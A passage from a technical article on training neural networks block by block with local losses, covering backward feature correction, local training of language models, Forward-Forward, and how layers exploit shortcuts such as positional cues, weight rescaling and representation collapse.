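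With a single cut, the method matched end-to-end training even on ImageNet, where a ResNet-101 had an error of 21.9%, against 22.0% end-to-end. Early blocks did better with a small weight on predicting the label, and later blocks with a larger one.

### Errors that later layers would have corrected

A block can learn the wrong feature even when no information is lost. Take two inputs, a and b, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and the target

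y = a² + 0.1·(a² + b²)²

The lower layer of a network can form only quadratic expressions. The upper layer can also read the inputs directly and square sums of what it receives. In the simple solution, the lower layer passes a² to the upper layer, which adds b², squares the sum, and adds a tenth of the result to the output.

If the lower layer trains alone, its loss is minimized by the quadratic closest to the whole target, which is 1.8a² + 0.8b² − 0.8. The b² term doesn't belong in this feature. It appears because the lower layer is approximating the second term of the target, which is too complex for it to represent.

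Suppose both layers train on the final loss, and the upper layer has learned half of the second term. Only the other half remains as error, so the best fit for the lower layer becomes 1.4a² + 0.4b², apart from a constant. Once the upper layer has learned 90% of the term, the best fit is 1.08a² + 0.08b². This cleaner feature helps the upper layer fit the rest of the term. With a stopped gradient between the layers, the upper layer's progress doesn't affect the lower layer's loss, so the lower layer stays at 1.8a² + 0.8b².

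Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, named this process and proved that it works for one family of functions. Their example is the function x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ + 0.1·(x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ + x3²)². A lower layer trained alone on this function might learn (x1² + √0.1·x3²)² instead of x1⁴.

The functions in their theorem are themselves deep networks, built from layers of the form

G_ℓ(x) = σ(Σ_j W_{ℓ,j}·G_j(x)), with σ(z) = z²

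where j runs over some of the earlier layers, including at least one that a skip connection reaches. Each layer squares its inputs, so layer ℓ computes a polynomial of degree 2^ℓ. The network that has to learn the function has the same form. Allen-Zhu and Li add several conditions. If the input has d numbers, layer ℓ of the target has only about d^(1/2^ℓ) units, so the target narrows quickly with depth. Each layer contributes much less to the output than the one before, a condition they call the information gap. The inputs follow a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the number of layers L grows more slowly than log log d.

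Under these conditions, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that trains all layers together learns any function in the family to any error ε, using time and data polynomial in d/ε. They also proved that several simpler learners (kernel methods, linear regression on features fixed in advance, and two-layer networks) need far more, about d raised to a power proportional to 2^L, to reach even a crude approximation.

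The proof uses the fact that a single quadratic function is much easier to learn than a high-degree polynomial learned all at once. The network first learns a rough approximation of degree 4. The next layer then reaches degree 8 by learning only a quadratic function of the hidden features in that approximation, and later layers continue in the same way. Each stage inherits the errors of the previous one, so the process would fail if they were never corrected. Backward feature correction corrects them because each new layer removes part of the complex remainder that had distorted the layers below it. The information gap keeps this distortion small at the start.

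The lower bounds don't cover layer-wise training. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that they do not believe it can learn these functions in polynomial time. In the published abstract (2023), they write that no existing algorithm, layer-wise training included, "is known to be efficient" on such tasks. Moon and colleagues describe the work as a proof that layer-wise training cannot match end-to-end learning, which is more than the theorem proves. The theorem also describes what happens as d grows without limit, which is far from networks of practical size. With natural logarithms, log log d is only about 2.6 when d is a million.

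Some of the conditions resemble real data. On CIFAR-10, a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of the images correctly, while going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point, roughly as the information gap requires. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the first layer of the image classifier AlexNet for 80 epochs with the later layers frozen, until its features stopped improving. When they unfroze the later layers, the first layer's features began to improve again. The evidence is a set of pictures of the features, which illustrate the idea but do not measure how much the correction improves accuracy.

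The two explanations call for different remedies. In the quadratic example, the upper layer receives a and b directly, so the lower layer's mistake loses no information, and a reconstruction term would not correct it. The mistake makes the network less efficient, because the upper layer has to find more of the structure by itself.

### Language models in two and four blocks

Local training might hurt language models more than image classifiers, because a language model has to predict every next token rather than one label per picture. Moon and colleagues measured this with two Llama-style models, one with 125M parameters and 12 layers and the other with 400M parameters and 24 layers. They trained each model end to end, in two blocks, and in four blocks, always on 20 tokens of web text per parameter (2.7 billion tokens for the smaller model and 7.5 billion for the larger).

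They compared the models by the loss of the final output layer on held-out text, in nats per token, a nat being the unit of cross-entropy when one uses natural logarithms. End-to-end training reached 2.771 nats at 125M parameters and 2.418 at 400M. Local training raised the loss by these amounts:

| Heads on the earlier blocks | 125M, 2 blocks | 125M, 4 blocks | 400M, 2 blocks | 400M, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
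| Feed-forward | +0.046 | +0.132 | +0.041 | +0.112 |
| Transformer | +0.028 | +0.078 | +0.032 | +0.075 |
| Transformer, first one also predicts the token after next | +0.017 | +0.074 | +0.027 | +0.062 |
| Transformer, all also predict the token after next | same as row above | +0.082 | same as row above | +0.086 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing among. The largest gap, 0.132 nats, corresponds to a perplexity increase of 14%, and the smallest, 0.017 nats, to an increase of less than 2%.

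In the first three rows, the gap more than doubles from two blocks to four. But two blocks have one cut between them and four blocks have three, so the gap per cut mostly stays about the same or falls. The four-block gap also shrinks from the smaller model to the larger, though with two blocks it grows slightly in two of the three cases. The four-block result is encouraging for training big models this way, but each of the four blocks has six layers in the larger model instead of three, so the smaller gap may be due as much to deeper blocks as to model size.

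Moon and colleagues also tracked the loss at every block during training. With four blocks, the four curves nearly coincided. The first block's head predicted the next token almost as well as the whole network did, so the later blocks added little, as in the image classifiers of Wang and colleagues. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia. They note that the pattern fits with earlier blocks failing to prepare features for later ones, but doesn't show that any particular information is missing.

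Replacing the feed-forward heads with Transformer heads removed between 22% and 41% of the gap. All the models are compared at their final output, without the extra heads, so the improvement must come from better representations in the blocks. The block losses all fell but remained just as close together, so each block was still being optimized mainly for its own prediction. A Transformer head has attention, and it also has more parameters and more depth than a feed-forward head. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped.

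Predicting the token after next helped at the first boundary. With one cut, it lowered the loss by a further 0.011 nats at 125M parameters and 0.005 at 400M. With three cuts, adding it to the first block alone lowered the loss by 0.004 and 0.013 nats, respectively, but adding it to all three earlier blocks made the model worse than not using it at all. The harm seems to come from the deeper boundaries rather than from the heavier weight that the first block put on the second token in that version (0.75, compared with 0.5 when only the first block predicted it). Another run at 125M parameters used 0.5 at every block and did no better, with a gap of 0.085 nats.

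Moon and colleagues' tentative explanation is that a loss on the second token makes the first block keep information about the more distant future, which the many layers after it can still use to improve the prediction. Close to the output, they suggest, too few layers remain to use that information, and the harder target competes with predicting the next token.

Each configuration was run only once, with the same random seed, so the small differences deserve caution. The only estimate of noise comes from two identical 125M runs, which had gaps of 0.017 and 0.020 nats. By that estimate, the 0.004-nat gain is uncertain, while the 0.013-nat gain is about five times the noise. The comparison also gives every method the same number of tokens and ignores the computation that the heads add. If the end-to-end model had used that much extra computation to train on more text, the gap would almost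 certainly have been larger.

Wu and colleagues found that local training fell further behind backpropagation as language models grew, contrary to Moon and colleagues' results. They trained Transformers with 7M to 124M parameters, using either backpropagation or a local cross-entropy loss at every layer. Local training had 1.2 times the perplexity of backpropagation in the smallest model and 1.5 times in the largest. The results probably differ because the number of cuts grew with the model in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Their smallest Transformer had two layers and their largest had twelve, each with its own loss, whereas Moon and colleagues kept to four blocks.

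### Why Forward-Forward falls further behind

Forward-Forward does far worse. In the same experiment, its perplexity was 3.7 times that of backpropagation in the smallest model and 9.2 times in the largest, and it did not improve between 51M and 124M parameters. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues measured accuracies of 31% to 42% for methods based on goodness and 95% to 96% for backpropagation. Local methods with richer losses were 5 to 8 points behind backpropagation.

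They give two theoretical reasons. One is the leftover error described earlier, which arises because layers that train together keep shifting each other's inputs. Let V_k be the layers' average distance from their best achievable losses after k steps. Their theorem states that

V_k ≤ (1 − ημ/2)^k·V_0 + C

where η is the learning rate and μ measures how steeply the losses fall towards their minima. The first term vanishes as training goes on, but the constant C remains. It grows exponentially with how strongly the layers amplify a change in their input.

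The proof assumes a network in which each of L layers adds 1/L of its output to a running sum. It also assumes that activations stay bounded, that goodness varies smoothly, that each layer's loss has limited sensitivity to its input, and that training examples pull the weights in sufficiently different directions at the start. The weights must also stay near their starting values.

C is only an upper bound, so the true leftover error may be smaller. There is some reason to suspect that it is, because smaller steps shift the next layer's input less, yet C does not include the learning rate. In a toy version with 2 to 16 layers, the loss fell quickly for about a thousand steps, then slowed at a level that depended on depth. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the plateau is real, but the experiment does not show that shifting inputs caused the slowdown.

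Their other reason is that representations become more alike with depth. For N inputs, let Σ_ℓ be the table of similarities between their representations at layer ℓ, scaled so that identical representations have a similarity of 1. If every entry is 1, the layer can no longer tell any inputs apart. Writing J for that table, they proved that

‖Σ_ℓ − J‖ ≤ C′·e^(−|λ|ℓ/2)·‖Σ_0 − J‖

where λ is the average rate at which a layer stretches or shrinks small differences and C′ is a random factor that does not depend on ℓ. If λ is −0.2, for example, the exponential factor is 0.37 after ten layers and 0.14 after twenty.

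This result depends on strong assumptions: the weights of every layer must be independent draws from the same distribution, λ must be negative, and the representations must already be fairly similar. Training makes the weights of different layers depend on each other and on the data, so the independence assumption fits a randomly initialized network better than a trained one. The Forward-Forward loss doesn't appear in the theorem, so the theorem would apply equally to the starting weights of a network about to be trained by backpropagation.

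The two methods differ in whether training can reverse the contraction. When two images of different classes have nearly the same representation at some layer, backpropagation can still push the representations apart, because the errors at the output differ and so do the gradients that reach the layer. In Forward-Forward, each layer's gradient depends on that layer's own goodness, which is nearly the same for both images. Wu and colleagues proved a version of this contrast, in which backpropagation keeps at least a share e^(−8ρ) of the diversity of its error signals at every layer, where ρ bounds how strongly the layers transform signals on their way back. The guarantee is weak unless ρ is small, since the share is already below 2% at ρ = 0.5.

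In their most informative experiment, they trained a 12-layer image classifier with the Forward-Forward loss and varied how many layers shared a block. The best accuracy was 53.0% with every layer on its own, 67.6% with four blocks of three layers, 76.2% with two blocks of six, and 78.7% with no gradient cuts. Backpropagation with its usual loss reached 85.7%, 33 points more than training every layer on its own. About 26 of those points therefore come from removing the cuts and about 7 from replacing the Forward-Forward loss. All figures are averages over three seeds.

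The layers' error signals also became more diverse as the blocks grew. To test whether diversity itself matters, Wu and colleagues gave all directions in a smaller network's updates equal strength. Forward-Forward improved from 47.4% to 57.7%, while backpropagation gained just over one point. Forward-Forward still trailed backpropagation by 21 points, so a lack of diversity in the updates can explain only part of the problem.

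### Wide networks lose less

If a layer discards information partly because it has no room for it, a wider layer should discard less. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, tested this on convolutional networks with four and eight layers. The four-layer network normally had 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels in its successive layers, and they multiplied these numbers by factors from 0.25 to 32.

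The networks learned from CIFAR-10 images without labels, using a loss called Barlow Twins. It takes two randomly altered versions of each image and rewards features that agree between the two versions without duplicating each other. In layer-wise training, each layer of the four-layer network trained for 250 epochs and was then frozen, while end-to-end training ran for 1,000 epochs. To measure the result, Mansur and Zylberberg classified each test image by a vote among the 200 training images with the most similar representations. One set of runs gave these accuracies:

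| Width | End to end | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 55.4% | 50.4% |
| 1× | 67.7% | 63.6% |
| 4× | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| 8× | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 16× | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| 32× | 75.4% | 78.3% |

The reversal at the greatest width appeared with all three seeds tested. The training settings were chosen to suit end-to-end training, which makes the result more convincing. But part of the reversal comes from a decline in the end-to-end network. At 32 times the normal width, that network peaked at 77.4% after 260 epochs, less than a point behind, and then got worse. A learning rate that decreased over time raised its final accuracy to 77.1%.

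With eight layers, widening the network sixteenfold improved layer-wise training by 12.0 points and end-to-end training by 0.1 points. Layer-wise training still finished slightly behind end-to-end training, and the gap was larger when both methods were judged at their best epoch. With another unsupervised loss, SimCLR, the gap in the four-layer network also narrowed with width but didn't close.

Among the widest four-layer networks, the one trained end-to-end reached a lower Barlow Twins loss than the one trained layer by layer but classified images less accurately. Past a certain point, a lower loss no longer meant better features for classification. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that freezing the early layers may protect class information that long training on this loss would have gradually removed. Such a reversal is less likely in language-model pretraining, where researchers judge the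 model by the same kind of loss it trains on.

The experiments did not cover supervised training, networks with skip connections, or networks deeper than eight layers. Widening the layers is also a memory-intensive remedy, since multiplying every channel count by 32 multiplies the number of weights between hidden layers by about 1,000. That would cancel much of the memory saving from local training.

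### What the remedies have in common

The remedies that narrow the gap mostly work by giving earlier blocks some information about what later blocks will need. They differ in how directly that information comes from the later blocks.

The simplest remedy is to use larger blocks, since each layer receives gradients from the later layers in its block. Overlapping blocks let a later loss influence earlier blocks through the layers they share. Moon and colleagues report results from Laskin and colleagues for a small language model, where backpropagation reached a loss of 3.62, overlapping blocks 3.66, two separate blocks 3.73 and single layers 3.76. The benefit of overlap was less clear in a somewhat larger model, where overlapping blocks reached 3.68 and two separate blocks 3.65.

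A head that resembles the later layers, or contains a copy of one, approximates how the rest of the network will process the block's output. Predicting the token after next is more indirect, because it uses only the training text and relies on the designer's guess that later layers will benefit from information about tokens further ahead.

The reconstruction term and greater width fit this pattern only loosely, because neither gives a block information about the blocks that follow. The reconstruction term trains a block to keep whatever helps rebuild the input, and greater width lets it keep more, which may include what later blocks need. This may be why the reconstruction term recovered less of the gap when there were many blocks, although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

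The best local loss also seems to depend on how far a block is from the output. Wang and colleagues found that early blocks should put less weight on the label, and Moon and colleagues found that only the first block should be trained to predict beyond the next token. In both cases, the earliest blocks did better when trained on a loss that differed more from the final one.

A designer who cuts gradients only to save memory or communication can use any of these remedies if its overhead is low enough. If the goal is to keep a later loss from shaping earlier layers, a reconstruction term is more suitable because it preserves information without any signal from that loss. Overlapping blocks and copied layers let the later loss influence earlier blocks again.

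## How layers exploit their own local losses

A block can lower its local loss without learning what its designers intended. They choose a local loss because they expect that lowering it will require a useful ability, such as recognising objects or predicting text. If there is an easier way to lower the loss, known as a shortcut, training may find that instead.

Stopping the final loss's gradient from reaching a block removes one safeguard against shortcuts that lower the block's local loss but raise the final loss. Suppose a small change to the block's weights would lower its local loss by 0.1 but raise the final loss by 2. If both losses train the block, the change raises their sum by 1.9, so gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction. If only the local loss trains the block, gradient descent makes the change because it lowers that loss.

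### Encoding position instead of meaning

Moon and colleagues split their 125M-parameter language model in half and tried a contrastive loss on the first block, using the InfoNCE loss from Greedy InfoMax, adapted to text. Given the block's output at one position, a head had to pick out the block's output at a later position from a set of candidates. They hoped this would force the block to predict the text that comes next. The second block kept the ordinary next-token loss.

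In the first experiment, the wrong candidates came from the same 4,096-token sequence, so a uniform guess would give a loss of ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats. The local loss fell as low as 0.09 nats and was about 0.28 when Moon and colleagues stopped the run at step 4,000 of a planned 5,100. At 0.28 nats, the head typically gives the right candidate a probability of about 76%. But the loss at the model's final output stalled near 7.25 nats, compared with about 2.9 when the first block trains on next-token prediction. A uniform guess over the 32,000-token vocabulary would give a loss of 10.4 nats, so the model had probably learned little beyond which tokens are common.

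The block had solved its task using position alone. Within one sequence, every candidate sits at a different position. If the output at position 100 encodes the number 100 and the output at position 105 encodes 105, a head that has to pick out the candidate five places ahead only needs to add five, whatever the words are. Moon and colleagues point out that a Transformer's representations carry absolute position, unlike those of the convolutional networks in earlier work on contrastive losses.

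The block also produces the candidates itself, so it can make the task easier by encoding position more strongly and dropping everything else. Next-token prediction can't be made easier this way, because the text fixes the targets. No other loss counteracted the change, because the token embeddings and the first block were trained only by the contrastive loss and received no gradient from predicting text. The second block was trained to predict text, but its input contained little besides position.

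To make position useless, Moon and colleagues next took wrong candidates from the same position in other sequences of the batch. A block that encodes only position then can't get its loss below about 2.8 nats, the expected loss from guessing at random among roughly 16 sequences. They also added next-token prediction to the first block's loss to keep the block from discarding the text.

The contrastive loss still fell to about 0.5 nats, because the block now combined position with document identity. Different sequences usually come from different documents, so a rough representation of the document was enough for the block to identify the right candidate without predicting anything about the coming text.

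The next-token loss prevented a collapse, but the model finished 0.154 nats behind end-to-end training. The gap was only 0.028 nats when the same cut was used with a Transformer head and next-token prediction alone. So the contrastive term made the first block's output worse for the second block, even though the next-token loss was training the same weights.

Each repair failed because a contrastive loss makes a cue useless only when the right and wrong candidates share it. Wrong candidates from the same sequence still differ from the right one in position, and those from the same position in other sequences usually differ in document. To remove both cues, the wrong candidates would have to share the right one's document and position. Since a sequence has only one output at each position, they would have to come from other sequences cut from the same document. Even then, the block might tell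 two passages apart by their local topic. Moon and colleagues think a scheme that suppresses both cues might still work, but they did not design one.

The loss can work, since Löwe and colleagues used it to train useful image features. Whether it has an easy shortcut depends on what the representations contain and which candidates the designer offers.

### Reading the length of a vector

In Forward-Forward, each layer is trained to produce large activations for positive examples and small ones for negative examples. Suppose the first layer outputs (3, 4) for a positive example and (0.3, 0.4) for a negative one. The layer's goodness is the squared length of its output, so it is 25 for the positive example and 0.25 for the negative one.

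If the second layer receives these vectors unchanged, it can copy them. Its goodness is then also 25 and 0.25, and with a threshold of 2 its loss on the pair is only 0.16. It has nearly solved its task by reusing the first layer's output, and every later layer can do the same. According to *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024), layers often learn to copy their input if nothing prevents it.

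The normalising step described earlier prevents this by scaling both vectors to length 1, which makes them both (0.6, 0.8). The second layer then gives both examples the same goodness, whatever its weights are, so its loss on the pair can't fall below 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, which is the loss from giving each example a probability of one half. To get a lower loss on real data, the second layer has to use differences that the first layer's goodness did not capture.

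The first layer's answer may still be visible in the ratios between activations, which normalising preserves. If the negative example had produced (0.4, 0.3) instead, the normalised vectors would be (0.6, 0.8) for the positive example and (0.8, 0.6) for the negative one. A second layer could subtract the first number from the second, multiply by ten, and set any result below zero to zero. Its goodness would then be 4 for the positive example and 0 for the negative one, which again mostly repeats what the first layer found. Normalising stops a layer from using the length of its input as a shortcut, but it can't guarantee that each layer learns something new.

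Normalisation can also discard useful information, since the length of a layer's output may help to predict the label. *Mono-Forward* (2025) tested whether this explains Forward-Forward's poor accuracy, using networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Removing the normalisation did not close the gap to backpropagation. However, errors could travel between layers in that test, so the result is weak evidence of how isolated layers would behave if length were passed between them.

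The fixed length matters too. If a vector of d activations has length 1, its average squared activation is 1/d, so the signal weakens as layers get wider. Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, found that goodness in the deeper layers fell almost to zero at a width of 64. They fixed this by scaling the average squared activation to 1 instead.

### Making all the weights larger

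Normalising the input doesn't stop a layer from exploiting the scale of its own weights. Many versions of Forward-Forward drop the threshold and compare the two examples directly:

L = ln(1 + exp(G_neg − G_pos))

Suppose the positive example has a goodness of 1.1 and the negative one 1.0, which gives a loss of 0.64. If all the layer's weights grow tenfold, the activations do too, and the goodness grows a hundredfold, to 110 and 100. The loss drops to 0.00005, yet the positive example's goodness is still 10% higher than the negative one's.

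This happens in practice. Giannitrapani and Frezza found that goodness in the fastest-growing layer increased over ten epochs by a median factor of 119 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 133 on Imagenette (photographs from ten ImageNet classes) and 217 on CIFAR-10.

They tried two repairs. One was to return to the loss with a threshold, in which a large G_neg is costly. That limited the growth to a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The other was a goodness that does not depend on scale:

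G = zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z / C

Here z holds the layer's C values before negative values are set to zero, and Σ is a running estimate of their covariance on negative examples. If the weights grow tenfold, Σ eventually grows a hundredfold, and the goodness returns to its old level. Because the program detaches Σ, each gradient step still pushes towards larger weights, but the benefit disappears as Σ adjusts to them.

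The features were compared by training a linear classifier on the activations of all the layers. In a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 33.9% accuracy with the original loss, 32.1% with the threshold and 39.3% with the scale-free goodness. Across three datasets and three depths, the scale-free goodness beat the original loss in all nine cases, and in eight of them by 4 to 7 points.

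Giannitrapani and Frezza conclude that a loss must not depend on scale, and that limiting the growth doesn't help. The evidence for this is mixed. Dividing by Σ also corrects for correlations between activations, so the scale-free version differs from the original in more than scale. Another method, which scores only the most active units, did equally well on two of the three datasets even though its goodness still grew 6- to 19-fold. In narrow networks with 32 channels, the threshold loss did slightly better than the scale-free goodness. The shortcut clearly exists, but nobody has shown how much it reduces accuracy.

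Layers trained on their own losses can make a network's features worse. On Imagenette, the top four layers of the seven-layer network lowered the classifier's accuracy by 7.1 points with the original loss and by 1.5 points with the scale-free one. On MNIST, extra layers helped under every loss.

### Shrinking activations that the next layer enlarges

Designers sometimes penalise the size of a layer's activations so that most of them become zero, which can make a network faster to run or easier to interpret. The usual choice is an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations' absolute values, which is 5 for the activations (3, 0, 2). Multiplying them by 0.01 gives (0.03, 0, 0.02) and cuts the penalty to 0.05. If the next layer's weights grow a hundredfold, its output stays the same. The penalty has then fallen by 99% without any more activations becoming zero.

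*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this problem in sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) extends the argument to any smooth penalty that is lowest at zero. Penalties on weights have the same weakness. Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang (2026) explain in *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* that a network can escape a penalty on a neuron's outgoing weights by enlarging its incoming ones.

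In all these cases, one combined loss trains the weights on both sides, but the shortcut can also arise when the gradient is stopped between them. In the two-weight network from the first section, suppose that y = w2·sg(h), the desired output is 3, and a penalty on h has reduced it from 1 to 0.01. The final loss can't push h back up, but it still trains w2, and it reaches zero at w2 = 300. Each weight is trained only by its own loss, yet the increase in w2 offsets the penalty's effect on the output. A block's auxiliary head can compensate in the same way, so the local prediction need not get worse.

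The adjustment may be slow. The gradient on w2 contains a factor of h, so with h = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes only 0.001% of the remaining error. Optimisers that adapt the learning rate for each weight can make this much faster.

One repair is to fix the length of the outgoing weight vectors, as the 2024 work on sparse autoencoders does. Kulick and colleagues apply the constraint to each neuron separately, because each can rescale independently. They prove that the best solutions are equivalent to those under a particular joint penalty on the incoming and outgoing weights. But if the penalised activations feed another block, the constraint has to cover weights that the other block trains.

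A measure that ignores scale avoids this, because it depends only on the block's own activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses one that, apart from a learned offset, is

(‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

where z lists one unit's activations on n inputs, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖z‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four inputs, the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) score 0 and (1, 1, 1, 1) score 1. Multiplying either vector by 0.01 changes nothing. Another option is to keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero, although the resulting jumps can make training harder.

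Even when rescaling is impossible, an L1 penalty still shrinks activations that should stay large. Suppose a feature's true value is 1 and an autoencoder is trained to output the f that minimises (1 − f)² + f. The minimum is at f = 0.5, even though f = 1 would reproduce the feature perfectly.

L1 penalties can nevertheless produce real zeros. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) added an L1 penalty to the feed-forward layers of language models, along with an activation function that outputs exactly zero for negative inputs. With a target of 90% zeros, one model's loss was only 0.93% higher than the ordinary version's. They counted the zeros and raised the penalty's weight by 3% at every step with too few. Under that rule, the weight would grow enough to offset a hundredfold rescaling in only about 156 steps, which may help explain why rescaling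 did not defeat the penalty.

Counting zeros also has a weakness, because a neuron that never activates adds a zero for every input. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), more than 30% of neurons trained with the recommended L1 penalty stayed inactive for at least one full training step, or about a million tokens. This did no evident harm to performance, but part of the measured sparsity came from inactive neurons rather than selective ones.

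### When normalisation undoes the suppression

Normalising vectors prevents the length shortcut in Forward-Forward because it removes length from the next layer's input. The same property is a weakness for a method that works by making some activations small. Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem when they tried to make the neurons of language models easier to interpret.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted each neuron to represent one recognisable feature. They replaced the usual activation function with

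SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax turns the vector x into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for larger entries. This mostly preserves a feature that sits in one neuron and suppresses a feature spread over several. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0).

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's average and divides by its standard deviation. But normalisation also reverses much of the suppression. The vector (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), as it would have if SoLU had never shrunk it. The concentrated feature in the example was about seven times as large as the spread-out one before normalisation, but is the same size afterwards.

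Neurons in SoLU models looked easier to interpret. In a blinded comparison, evaluators quickly found an explanation for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, and for about 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the gap was smaller, at 42% against 33%. But the evaluators looked at activations before normalisation, while the rest of the network uses the normalised activations. A researcher sorted about a thousand examples for one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. That check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the idea that features were hidden in small activations.

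In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues are more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, which is based only on the text that activates a neuron most strongly. Further experiments made them doubt that this text is a good guide to the neuron's weaker activations, especially when a designer optimises for clean strong ones. In later work, they examine the full range of activations.

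The SoLU example shows that a later operation can restore what an earlier one suppressed without learning any large weights, although SoLU models train end to end with no penalty on activation size, so no layer is exploiting a local loss. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) warns that the trainable scale in a normalisation layer can also make activations in the next feed-forward layer less sparse by shrinking that layer's inputs, and proposes restricting the scale during training.

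### Comparing the local loss with a shortcut's score

A block's local loss can fall whether the block is learning the intended skill or a shortcut. To tell which, a designer can track the local loss alongside the final loss and the score that a simple shortcut would achieve. The designer can compute the final loss without sending its gradient to the block.

Sometimes the shortcut's score follows from the task. With 16 candidates at the same position, knowing the position alone can't give a loss below ln 16. For an activation penalty, one can multiply the activations by a constant and recompute it. In other cases, the designer can train the head on nothing but the suspected cue, such as the position and a document label. The examples above compare as follows:

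| Local loss | Its value | Lowest value using a shortcut alone | Effect on the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, candidates from the same sequence | 0.28 | Position: near 0 | Loss stalls near 7.25 |
| Contrastive, candidates from other sequences, with next-token loss | 0.5 | Position: 2.8; position and document: near 0 | Loss 0.154 above end-to-end |
| L1 penalty after rescaling by 0.01 | 0.05 | Rescaling: as low as one likes | None |

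In the first row, the block's loss is far below chance, but position alone could explain this. In the second row, a loss of 0.5 rules out position as the only cue, but not position combined with document identity, so a single comparison isn't enough. A more direct test is to remove the cue and see whether the local loss rises. If the first block's loss went back to chance when all candidates shared a position, the block must have been relying on position.

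The final loss is the clearest warning sign in the first row, but it can't be used to detect rescaling, because rescaling doesn't change the output. To detect rescaling, the designer has to check the next layer's weights and count the active units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends recording the size of the decoder's weights and reporting sparsity, reconstruction and downstream loss separately.

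A poor final loss doesn't prove that a block took a shortcut, since blocks that predict the next token without one also fall short of end-to-end training. It helps to compare local losses with the gradient stopped at the same point, as Moon and colleagues did with and without the contrastive term.

A better local measure also can't replace measuring the network's final accuracy. In Giannitrapani and Frezza's experiments, the scale-free version of Forward-Forward had the best accuracy, even though its relative difference between positive and negative goodness was the smallest at every depth. That difference seems a natural way to check a layer because enlarging the weights doesn't change it.

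## Stopping the gradient into a learned target

The target of a loss usually comes from the data. In some methods the network computes its own target, so it could also lower the loss by making the target easier to predict. In the extreme case, called complete collapse, the encoder (the part of a network that turns an input into a representation) gives every input the same vector. The target is then trivial to predict and the loss is zero, but the representation is useless.

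Designers often guard against collapse by stopping the gradient into the target. The same encoder usually produces both the prediction and the target, so the loss still reaches the encoder's weights through the prediction.

### How SimSiam and BYOL work

SimSiam and BYOL learn image representations without labels, by training a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture. SimSiam is the simpler method. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, train it on each image as follows:

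1. The program makes two views of the image, x1 and x2, by random cropping, flipping and colour changes.
2. The encoder f turns them into vectors, z1 = f(x1) and z2 = f(x2).
3. A small network h, the predictor, tries to predict z2 from z1.
4. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between h(z1) and sg(z2), which is −1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.
5. The program swaps the views, averages the two losses, and updates f and h.

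In step 4 the encoder learns only through z1, and after the swap it learns only through z2. Each half of the loss therefore treats its target as fixed and pulls the prediction towards it.

BYOL came a few months earlier. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, compute the target with a second network that has the same design as the encoder. No gradient reaches this target network. Its weights ξ slowly follow the encoder's weights θ instead:

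ξ ← τ·ξ + (1 − τ)·θ

Training starts with τ = 0.996, so each step at first moves the target network 0.4% of the way to the current encoder. If τ were 0, the target would come from the current encoder, as in SimSiam.

The idea for BYOL came from an experiment with a target that cannot collapse because it is never trained. Grill and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a random network's representations of ImageNet photographs, and it reached 1.4% accuracy over a thousand classes. They then trained a second network to predict the random network's outputs, and a linear classifier on the second network's representations reached 18.8%. If predicting a poor target gives a better representation, that representation can serve as the next target, and the process can be repeated. BYOL's moving average does this continuously, and the full method reached 74.3%.

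### Removing one part at a time

Both groups removed parts of their methods and measured ImageNet accuracy in the same way, after 100 passes through the data for SimSiam and 300 for BYOL:

| Change | SimSiam | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 72.5% |
| Let the gradient into the target | 0.1% | not reported |
| Remove the predictor | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Take the target from the current encoder | already does | 0.3% |
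| The same, with a faster-learning predictor | not reported | 66.5% |

An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss dropped almost immediately to −1, its lowest possible value. They also scaled each output vector to length 1 and measured the standard deviation of each coordinate across images. It fell to zero without the stop-gradient but stayed near 0.022 with it, which is about the value for 2,048-dimensional vectors spread evenly in all directions.

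The stop isn't enough by itself either. Without a predictor, both halves of the loss compare z1 with z2. One half trains the encoder through z1 and the other through z2, so together they give half the gradient of a loss with no stop, which only halves the learning rate.

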